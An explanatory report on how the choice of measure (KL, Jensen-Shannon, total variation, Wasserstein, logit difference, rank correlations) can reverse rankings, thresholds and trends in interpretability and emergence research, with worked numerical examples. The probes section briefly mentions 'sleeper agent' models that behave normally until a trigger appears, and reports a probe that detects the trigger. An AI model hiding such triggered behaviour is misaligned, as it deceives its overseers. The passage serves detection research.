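# How the Choice of Divergence Measure Changes Conclusions in Model Internals Research

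## What do researchers compare inside a model, and with which measures?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a network's designers choose how it learns but not what it learns. Training produces an enormous table of numbers, and reading them explains very little, so researchers run experiments. They record what the network computes on the way to an answer, overwrite parts of it, fit simpler models to it, and compare the results across inputs, methods or whole networks.

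Nearly all of these comparisons produce a number, using a formula the researcher chooses. A different formula gives a different number, which matters only when it changes the conclusion, as it sometimes does.

In this report, a measure is any statistic that scores a result or compares two things. Papers in the field usually call this a "metric", but they use the term loosely. In mathematics, a metric must obey certain rules, one of which is that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Several popular measures, including KL divergence, break that rule.

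### From tokens to a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, in which the model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned during training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

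The numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. Researchers treat them as a vector, a point or arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Many papers call activations "representations", and Ferrando and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Reading the stream after every layer for a single token gives 131,072 numbers, so any comparison has to summarize them.

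After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation vector into logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, an invented model with only three tokens to choose from might give "Rome" a logit of 4, "Paris" 2 and "Milan" 0 after the text "The Colosseum is in". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model draws its next token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

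Adding 1 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a single logit can raise the corresponding probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. So even a change in a model's output can reasonably be measured in more than one way.

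### Four tools for looking inside

**Activation patching** means replacing an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and measuring how the output changes. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher saves the activations from "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its saved value. The researcher then checks the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a large change in these logits suggests that the patched activation carries information about it.

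A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that the researcher thinks produces some behaviour. To test one, the researcher replaces all activations outside it with those from a different input and checks whether the behaviour persists. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit matches the full model's behaviour under a given test of this kind. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

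Researchers use **sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) because single neurons are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that might respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE is a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents one concept. Training balances a small squared error between the original vector and its approximation against low activity in the dictionary.

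A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input or output from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Probes can also detect when an input triggers hidden behavior. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%.

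### The measures, sorted by what they compare

These tools produce probability distributions, single vectors, sets of vectors, or lists of alarm scores. The type of output rules out many measures but usually leaves more than one.

| What the researcher compares | Measure | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Two output distributions | KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence | The average log-ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. |
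| | Jensen–Shannon divergence | The average KL divergence of the two distributions from the midpoint between them. |
| | Total variation | The largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. |
| | Wasserstein distance | The least effort it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, where moving probability between distant outcomes costs more. |
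| Chosen answers within one output | Logit difference | The logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. |
| Two single vectors | Cosine similarity | How closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. |
| | Squared error | The sum of the squared gaps between matching entries. |
| Two whole sets of activations | CKA (centred kernel alignment) | How well two networks' tables of similarities between inputs line up, on a scale from 0 to 1. |
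| | RSA (representational similarity analysis) | How far two networks agree on which pairs of inputs are more alike and which are less. |
| | Procrustes | How closely two clouds of activations match after the best possible rotation or reflection, and usually after rescaling. |
| A detector's scores and the true labels | Accuracy | The share of cases that the detector classifies correctly. |
| | AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. |
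| | Recall at a fixed false positive rate | The share of positives that the detector catches when its threshold lets through only a set share of false alarms. |

RSA, CKA and Procrustes are also used outside AI. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, applies all three to the responses of populations of neurons. Its version of RSA uses only the order of the distances between inputs, not their size, which is one reason to expect RSA and CKA to sometimes give different results.

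Researchers can often choose measures from more than one group for the same experiment. To test whether two networks are alike, they can compare activations or outputs, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) calls representational and functional similarity. Each group also contains many measures. The survey mentions a benchmark, ReSi, that correlated more than 20 representational measures with three functional ones. With SAEs, researchers can report the squared error of the reconstructed vectors, or put those vectors back into the model and report how far the output distribution moved. These two results can disagree because later layers use some directions in the vector much more than others, so a large error may have little effect on the output while a small one changes the answer.

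### Three kinds of conclusion

Researchers usually use a divergence value to support a ranking (method A beats method B), a judgment that a result passes a threshold (this circuit is faithful) or a trend (models are converging). Changing the measure can alter any of these conclusions.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that identify the parts of an input on which a model's decision supposedly rested. Sufficiency, a standard score, measures whether the model's confidence in its prediction holds up when only the selected words are kept. Comprehensiveness measures whether that confidence falls when those words are deleted. Infidelity measures how well an explanation's importance scores predict what happens when the input changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures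 can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order on the same data, which is called a rank reversal. They conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral.

A proof that reversals can happen doesn't show how often they do, but there is evidence from circuits that they occur in practice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) scores the same pairs of circuits by KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, then checks each score against the circuits' behaviour on held-out data. For some pairs, all three measures give the worse circuit the better score, and for others only one or two do. The first case is more worrying because even a researcher who computed all three measures would see them agree.

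The choice of measure can have an even larger effect on whether a result passes a threshold. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. The task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. Mahale ran the search under 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of analytic choices leading from data to a conclusion, using each of four measures in a quarter of them. A circuit had to clear a threshold defined relative to the measure in use. The search found no passing circuit in 0.3% of specifications with comprehensiveness, 63.0% with KL divergence, 67.9% with logit difference and 77.9% with sufficiency.

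This result comes from one small model and one task. The gap also doesn't show which measure is right, since the same rule may be harder to pass on one scale than on another. But a reader who sees only "the circuit passed" can't tell whether the circuit is good or the rule was easy to pass on that scale.

Trends are the hardest of the three to check because they depend on many comparisons. A well-known example is the idea that networks trained independently on similar tasks converge on the same internal representations. Barez and colleagues write that the evidence for this strong form of convergence usually comes from representational similarity measures, and that recent studies have found the results fragile. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues mathematically that RSA and CKA should usually rise and fall together, but also shows that they can still rank models differently. If similarity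 rises with model size under one measure and stays flat under another, the conclusion that models converge applies only to the first measure until someone explains the difference.

Rankings are less sensitive to a change of scale than pass/fail verdicts and trends are. If a researcher squares every final score on a scale from 0 to 1, the methods stay in the same order. But a circuit that scored 0.8 now scores 0.64 and fails a cut-off of 0.7, and a straight trend line becomes a curve, which can make steady growth look sudden. Two measures can reverse a ranking only if they respond to different things in the data.

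### Metric-shopping

These choices leave room for metric-shopping, which is choosing the reported measure after seeing which one favours the desired conclusion, without disclosing it. Psychologists ran into the more general problem earlier: analysts with undisclosed flexibility can present almost anything as significant. Mahale credits Simmons and colleagues with naming this problem.

If two methods are equally good, and each of five measures independently favors one or the other with equal probability, the chance that at least one measure favors the researcher's own method is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Real measures tend to be correlated, which lowers this probability, though never below one half. The published number can be correct and still mislead readers, because they don't see the results from the other four measures.

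Computing many measures is fine, and often wise. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it because the extra measures take little compute compared with running the model. They suggest a big table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each measure. They also say that they trust logit difference most when the measures give conflicting results, and they explain why, so a reader can dispute the choice. Barez and colleagues ask for results on every dimension of their evaluation framework, including the unfavourable ones. They list cherry-picking among the field's bad habits. This is a practice closely related to metric-shopping, in which researchers show only the examples or tasks on which their method does well.

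A conclusion can depend on the measure even when the researcher didn't try several and report the most favorable one. A researcher may choose KL divergence before the experiment, out of habit or because the last paper used it, and report it faithfully. If logit difference would have reversed the result, the conclusion is as fragile as if the researcher had tried both and hidden one. Honest reporting protects readers from biased selection, but researchers still need to run a second measure to find out whether the conclusion depends on the first.

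## When do two measures rank the same methods differently?

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one case (a model, an input and two explanations of the model's output on it) where the measures rank the explanations in opposite orders, with no ties under either measure. They wrote the definition for explanations, but it works equally well for circuits, probes or anything else that both measures can score.

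Most pairs of genuinely different measures will rank two methods differently in at least one contrived case. It is more useful to know what must differ between two measures before such a reversal can happen.

### Rescaling the final score is safe, rescaling each item is not

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every method's final score, such as squaring scores between 0 and 1, leaves the ranking unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues use a special case of this to rewrite existing measures in a common form, allowing a score to be multiplied by a positive number and a constant to be added. Both numbers may vary with the input but not with the explanation, because adding more to one explanation's score than to another's could change their order.

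But most final scores are averages over many prompts, and applying an increasing function to each prompt's score before averaging can reverse the order of two methods. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021), a paper about scoring search engines, gives an example with sparkling wine. Two wineries make five wines each, and each wine's score is the upper limit of its sweetness class, in grams of sugar per litre. Winery X's wines score 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, with a mean of 14.6. Winery Y's score 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50, with a mean of 14.2, so X makes the sweeter wine on average. Squaring every score keeps all ten wines in the same order, but the means become 305.8 for X and 534.2 for Y. X's median is higher than Y's both before squaring (12 and 3) and after (144 and 9).

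Squaring gives extra weight to Y's one very sweet wine. When both lists are sorted by sweetness, X's wines are sweeter than Y's in the four lower positions and less sweet in the top one. If X's wines had been sweeter in all five, no increasing function could have reversed the order of the means. A researcher can run the same check on two methods by sorting their scores on the same number of prompts and seeing whether each method scores higher at some positions.

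Ferrante and colleagues cite an example from search research. A technique called blind feedback looks beneficial when researchers take the arithmetic mean over queries and harmful when they take the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging logarithms. They also replaced the values of standard search measures with evenly spaced ranks. On average, this changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

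### Common and differential effects

Changing the measure, or any other analytic choice, usually shifts every method's score. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) distinguish the common effect, which is the average shift across the methods compared, from the differential effect, which is how much the shift varies between methods. Only the differential effect can change how the methods rank.

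Suppose method A scores 0.70 and method B scores 0.66. If switching to another measure adds 0.05 to both scores, A stays ahead by 0.04. If it adds 0.02 to A and 0.08 to B, the average increase is still 0.05, but B now leads 0.74 to 0.72. B overtakes A whenever the change in its score exceeds the change in A's by more than the original gap.

So unequal shifts are necessary but not sufficient for a reversal. In Khaous and Wisniewski's study of how speech models represent vowels, one choice raised the scores of the six weakest systems by about 0.12 and those of the six strongest by about 0.03, which narrowed the gap between a strong model and its untrained counterparts without closing it. A large change in all the scores is therefore weak evidence that a conclusion is fragile, and even a tiny change can overturn a conclusion if the methods' scores were already close.

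KL divergence and accuracy have different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. A researcher who switches between them can compare the order of the methods under each measure, but not the size of the change in their scores.

### What the measures ignore and what they weigh

A measure is invariant to a change in the data if the change leaves the measure's value the same. Cosine similarity, for example, is invariant to changes in a vector's length. Suppose the activation vector (10, 0) has two reconstructions, (5, 0) and (9, 3). Cosine similarity ranks (5, 0) first, with a score of 1 against 0.95, because (5, 0) differs from the original only in length. Squared error ranks (9, 3) first, with an error of 10 against 25.

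Two measures can also weight the same errors differently, especially when the errors are rare and large. For example, say two forecasters give probabilities for two events, and both events happen. Forecaster A gave them 90% and 1%, and forecaster B gave both 25%. A does better on mean squared error, with 0.50 to B's 0.56. B does better on log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, with 1.39 to A's 2.36. This is because log loss heavily penalizes A's 1% forecast for an event that happened.

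Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains how proper scores can still disagree. For yes-or-no events, every proper score is a weighted average of simpler scores, one for each threshold between 0 and 1. The simple score for a 20% threshold penalizes a forecaster only for being on the wrong side of 20%, which is all that matters to someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while log loss puts much more weight on those near 0 and 1. In the example, B does better at thresholds between 1% and 25% and A does better between 25% and 90%, so the winner depends on which thresholds get more weight.

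One forecaster beats another under every proper score only if it does at least as well at every threshold. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019), a paper on financial risk, calls this situation rare. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) says the ranking may depend on the score when the forecasting models are wrong, when neither forecaster's information includes the other's, or when the sample is finite. A circuit is a deliberately incomplete copy of a model, so it will usually meet the first condition, and every experiment has a finite sample. Rankings can therefore reverse even between measures with good theoretical properties.

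### Averages, cut-offs and noise

Researchers who use the same measure can still get opposite rankings if they average in a different order. Suppose a researcher tests two circuits on two prompts by measuring how much of the full model's logit difference each circuit recovers.

| | Logit difference, prompt 1 | Logit difference, prompt 2 | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 1 | | |
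| Circuit A | 9 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Circuit B | 7 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

To get the ratio of means, the researcher averages the logit differences and then divides, which gives circuit A 9.1/11, or 0.83, and circuit B 8/11, or 0.73. To get the mean of ratios, the researcher divides on each prompt first. Circuit A recovers 90% and 10%, for an average of 0.50, and circuit B recovers 70% and 100%, for an average of 0.85.

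The ratio of means is a weighted average of the same percentages, with weights of 10/11 and 1/11, so the prompt on which the full model is more confident largely determines the result. The mean of ratios weights both prompts equally, but it becomes unstable when the full model's logit difference on some prompt is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number can produce an enormous percentage. The score of at least one published circuit rose substantially when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, switched from the ratio of means to the mean of ratios.

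A cut-off can reverse a ranking because it ignores how far each score is from the pass mark. If method A scores 0.55 on each of four prompts, and method B scores 0.95 on three and 0.45 on the fourth, B has the higher mean, 0.83 to 0.55. But with a pass mark of 0.5, A passes four times and B passes three. With a pass mark of 0.6, A never passes and B still passes three times.

Some reversals are only noise. Suppose A is better than B by only one standard error of the measured gap. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a measure will rank B first about 16% of the time. Two measures with independent errors would disagree about 27% of the time, even though both would rank A first with enough data. Measures computed on the same prompts share much of their error, so they should disagree less often. Researchers can check by repeating the comparison on fresh prompts, since a reversal caused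 by noise won't keep recurring in the same direction.

### How much agreement is enough?

Papers often summarize how well two measures agree with a rank correlation, which is 1 when they put the methods in the same order and −1 when the orders are exactly opposite. For Spearman's version, the researcher replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. If there are no ties, this equals

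1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of methods and *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. Kendall's version counts pairs of methods. It is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

Suppose one measure ranks five methods A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four methods have moved by one place, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are in opposite orders, so Kendall's correlation is 0.6. The two measures put different methods first, even though both correlations are fairly high.

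If Kendall's correlation between two measures is τ, they rank a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs of methods in opposite order. At τ = 0.6, one pair in five is reversed, which for 20 methods means 38 of the 190 pairs. Spearman's correlation has no exact conversion, but if the two sets of scores are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about one reversed pair in four. The reversed pairs are mostly methods that rank close together. Reversals therefore matter little for separating good methods from very poor ones, but they matter a lot for the typical paper, which claims that a new method narrowly beats the previous best.

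A rank correlation also depends on which methods are being compared. Khaous and Wisniewski found a correlation of 0.94 between the rankings that CKA and Procrustes gave to 27 representations. It fell to 0.78 when they dropped 11 controls, mostly untrained networks. Almost any measure separates trained networks from untrained ones, so including these easy comparisons makes the measures look more interchangeable than they are.

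### Trends, and the dispute over emergent abilities

Changing the measure can change the conclusion even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose three models of increasing size get 80%, 90% and 95% of individual tokens right, and a task counts as solved only if all ten tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, the models solve 0.80¹⁰, 0.90¹⁰ and 0.95¹⁰ of the tasks, or about 11%, 35% and 60%. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but progress slows in per-token accuracy, with gains of 10 points and then 5, and stays steady in the exact-match score, with two gains of about 25 points. A smaller model with a per-token accuracy of 50% would solve only about one task in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a test with 200 questions.

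This arithmetic was central to a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If abilities do emerge this way, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers' choice of measure had produced the apparent jumps in ability as models grew. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when answers were four or five digits long. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts how many tokens are wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better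 than chance, so part of the jump had come from using too few questions to detect rare successes.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large set of tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. They also made image models seem to show emergent abilities by choosing suitable measures.

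The mathematical part of the argument has held up. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score with a threshold can jump however small the steps in the underlying quantity are, and concludes that such a jump is not by itself evidence of a discontinuity in the model. This shows that a jump can be an artefact, but whether all the reported jumps were artefacts is an empirical question, and the 2023 paper has held up less well on that question.

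Schaeffer and colleagues detected emergence on BIG-Bench partly with a score that divides the total improvement by the median step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this score can miss a large jump. In its example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points. The survey also names tasks, including modular arithmetic, where it finds discontinuities that a change of measure doesn't explain.

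Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models and plotted performance against pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts its training text) instead of size. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved. The turning point was the same for accuracy and for the probability of the correct answer, which has no threshold. Squared error was already falling before that point and fell faster after it. Performance climbs gradually after the turning point, so the change is more a bend in the curve than a jump, but a forecaster who had seen only the flat part would still not have predicted the improvement.

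Schaeffer's own follow-up also suggests that a continuous measure is not always enough. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how well models' scores on each question correlated with the computing power used to train them, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They started with the log-probability of the correct answer and converted it step by step into accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities changed neither Spearman's nor Kendall's correlation, as expected for an increasing function. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options then reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%, even though this step involves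 no threshold. The division makes the score depend on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers listed, which varies less predictably with scale. Switching to squared error did not restore the correlation, and converting to accuracy weakened it further.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that random variation between training runs can cause sudden jumps in performance, largely independently of the measure. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many network sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks succeeding and others failing almost completely. The clusters remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. As the networks grew,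 the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trains one network per size can therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on the seed. The choice of summary statistic also matters, because the most common result jumps at a certain size while the mean rises more smoothly.

These were small networks. Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with 80 runs, each of which reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and trained it further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the runs' MMLU results again split into two clusters, under both accuracy and a continuous loss.

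*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous statistics during training, including KL divergence and word length, and interprets them as a real reorganization of the model. Simultaneous jumps in several measures are better evidence than a jump in one, though statistics from the same training run aren't independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends varying the prompts and the subset of data as well as the measure, and looking for a mechanism.

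By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had concluded that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. A jump in behaviour need not coincide with a sudden change in the mechanism behind it. In grokking, a small network trained on a task such as modular arithmetic first memorizes its training examples. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply, but measures of the network's internals show the circuit responsible growing gradually long before the rise.

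## Do KL, Jensen-Shannon, total variation and Wasserstein agree on how far an output moved?

When researchers patch an activation, remove part of a network or compress a model, the next-token probabilities change. A divergence summarizes how far the new distribution, Q, is from the original, P. KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance are all zero when nothing has changed, but they can rank the sizes of two changes differently.

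Three tokens are enough to show this. Suppose a model gives them the probabilities P = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and a researcher compares two interventions:

- Q1 = (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) moves 10 percentage points of probability from the first token to the second.
- Q2 = (0.90999, 0.09, 0.00001) makes the third token 1,000 times less likely and gives the lost probability to the first.

### The four formulas

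**KL divergence** has the formula

KL(P‖Q) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a token under P and Q, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It has no upper limit. A token with *p* = 0 adds nothing, but a token with *q* = 0 and a positive *p* makes the whole sum infinite. Xian, He and colleagues (2026), in *VIA-SD*, describe KL as the extra log-loss from using one distribution to encode samples drawn from another.

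In the example, KL(P‖Q1) is 0.039 and KL(P‖Q2) is 0.059, so Q2 is farther from P. The third token comes up only once in 100 draws from P, but its probability under Q2 is 1,000 times too low, and this one token adds 0.01 × ln 1,000, or 0.069, to the sum. (The first token's slightly negative term brings it down to 0.059.)

KL isn't symmetric, and swapping the distributions reverses the ranking of Q1 and Q2. KL(Q1‖P) is 0.048 and KL(Q2‖P) is 0.010, because the third token is now weighted by its probability under Q2, which is almost zero. KL(P‖Q) heavily penalizes a new distribution that nearly rules out something the original sometimes produced, while KL(Q‖P) heavily penalizes one that produces something the original nearly ruled out. A paper that reports "the KL divergence" without a direction leaves out information that can change the ranking.

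**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares both distributions with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, and it can't become infinite because M, the average of P and Q, gives every token at least half the probability that P or Q does. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693, for distributions with no tokens in common. In the example it is 0.0106 for Q1 and 0.0034 for Q2.

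Papers use several versions of this formula. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports Jensen-Shannon with natural logarithms in some tables, with base-2 logarithms in another and as a square root in others, and explains which is which. Under those three conventions, Q1's divergence would be 0.0106, 0.0153 or 0.103. Changing the logarithm's base multiplies every value by the same constant, so it can't change a ranking, but taking the square root of each prompt's divergence before averaging can change one, for the same reason that squaring each wine's sweetness did.

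**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|.

Total variation is symmetric, runs from 0 to 1 and needs no special treatment of zeros. It equals the amount of probability that has moved, which is 0.10 for Q1 and 0.01 for Q2.

**Wasserstein distance** also depends on where the probability went. The researcher first sets a ground cost *c*(*a*, *b*) for moving one unit of probability from token *a* to token *b*. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the amount moved, then

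W(P, Q) = the minimum of Σ *f*(*a*, *b*) *c*(*a*, *b*) over all ways of turning P into Q.

Wasserstein distance is symmetric if the costs of moving probability between tokens are symmetric. It stays finite when some probabilities are zero, and it can't exceed the largest cost. If every pair of different tokens has a cost of 1, it equals total variation. But if the first two tokens are near-synonyms with a cost of only 0.05 between them, Q1's distance becomes 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 while Q2's stays at 0.01, so Q2 is now farther than Q1.

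| Divergence from P | Q1 | Q2 | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.039 | 0.059 | Q2 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.048 | 0.010 | Q1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0106 | 0.0034 | Q1 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.01 | Q1 |
| Wasserstein, all costs 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | Q1 |
| Wasserstein, tokens 1 and 2 at cost 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Q2 |

### Why the known bounds don't settle the order

Mathematicians have proved inequalities that tie these divergences together. Pinsker's inequality, which *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) uses to derive further bounds, gives

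KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV².

If total variation is 0.10, KL is at least 0.02. Total variation sets no upper limit on KL, because lowering a token's probability from a tiny value to zero makes KL infinite while barely changing total variation.

Total variation (TV) bounds Jensen-Shannon from below and above. The midpoint M is TV/2 away from both P and Q in total variation, so applying Pinsker's inequality to both halves of the formula gives a lower bound of TV²/2. The upper bound is TV × ln 2, which *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) credits to Lin. Jensen-Shannon must therefore be between 0.005 and 0.069 for Q1 and between 0.00005 and 0.0069 for Q2. These ranges overlap, so the two total variations alone don't determine which change had the larger Jensen-Shannon divergence.

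Sharper bounds wouldn't remove the problem, because *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) identifies distributions that reach the extremes. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence can also disagree on which of two changes is larger. Going from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55) gives a total variation of 0.10 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0050. Going from (0.99, 0.01, 0) to (0.99, 0, 0.01) gives a smaller total variation, 0.01, but a larger Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.0069.

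### Small changes

KL and Jensen-Shannon do agree when every probability changes by only a small fraction of itself. Write each new probability as *p* + *d*, where the changes *d* add up to zero. Then

KL(P‖Q) = −Σ *p* ln(1 + *d*/*p*).

For small *x*, ln(1 + *x*) is approximately *x* − *x*²/2. Substituting *d*/*p* for *x* gives −Σ*d* + ½ Σ *d*²/*p*, and the first sum is zero, so

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Σ *d*²/*p*.

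The midpoint M differs from P and from Q by only *d*/2. Each of the two KL terms in the Jensen-Shannon formula is therefore about ½ Σ (*d*/2)²/*p*, and so is their average:

JS(P, Q) ≈ ⅛ Σ *d*²/*p*.

For small changes, Jensen-Shannon is about a quarter of KL, and KL is nearly the same in either direction. *On f-Divergences* (2018) proves a general version of this result for a large family of divergences.

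Q2 isn't a small change in this sense, because the third token loses 99.9% of its probability. The approximation predicts a KL of 0.005, less than a tenth of the true value. If the researcher shrinks both interventions to a tenth of their size, the disagreement disappears, and Q1 is more than ten times as far from P as Q2 under both KL and Jensen-Shannon.

Total variation can still rank two changes differently from KL, however small the changes are. It is proportional to *d*, not *d*², and doesn't depend on the token's original probability. Starting from P again, moving 0.002 from the first token to the second gives twice the total variation of moving 0.001 from the third token to the first. But the smaller move has more than twice the KL (0.000054 against 0.000024), because it takes a tenth of a rare token's probability. Jensen-Shannon ranks the two moves in the same order as KL, and the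 Wasserstein order depends on the transport costs.

### Testing the case for Jensen-Shannon

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, argue in detail for choosing Jensen-Shannon over the other three. They want to find which sentence in a set of retrieved documents a model relied on to answer a question. Their method deletes one sentence at a time, computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without it at each token of the answer, and adds these up. The sentence with the highest total is the presumed source. They then rank attention heads and feedforward blocks in a similar way.

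Their objections to KL are largely sound. They point out that it grows very large when a deletion drives a token's probability close to zero, and that its direction can change the ranking of sentences, as in the three-token example. They also argue that Jensen-Shannon's upper limit makes scores comparable across layers. But the limit applies to each token, and their score is a sum over tokens, so longer answers can get higher scores. One of their examples gives the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" a score of 41.86. Even with base-2 logarithms, each token can contribute at most 1, so the score for such a short answer must be on a different scale from the formula's.

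One objection to Wasserstein is that there is no standard table of distances between the 152,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary. By edit distance, "Paris" is closer to "Party" than to "Lyon", even though Lyon is also a city. Distances between learned embeddings have a different problem, because a token's meaning depends on its context. This is a good reason not to use Wasserstein with an arbitrary table, but total variation also implicitly uses a table in which all tokens are equally far apart.

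The example Li and colleagues use against total variation is a stronger argument against Jensen-Shannon divergence. They start from P = (0.52, 0.43, 0.05) and consider two changes that each move 0.05 of probability to the second token. Taking it from the third token gives (0.52, 0.48, 0) and leaves the first token on top. Taking it from the first token gives (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) and makes the second token the top choice. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases, so they call it too coarse. But Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks the two changes in the wrong order. It is 0.018 for the harmless change, almost 14 times the 0.0013 for the one that changes the top choice.

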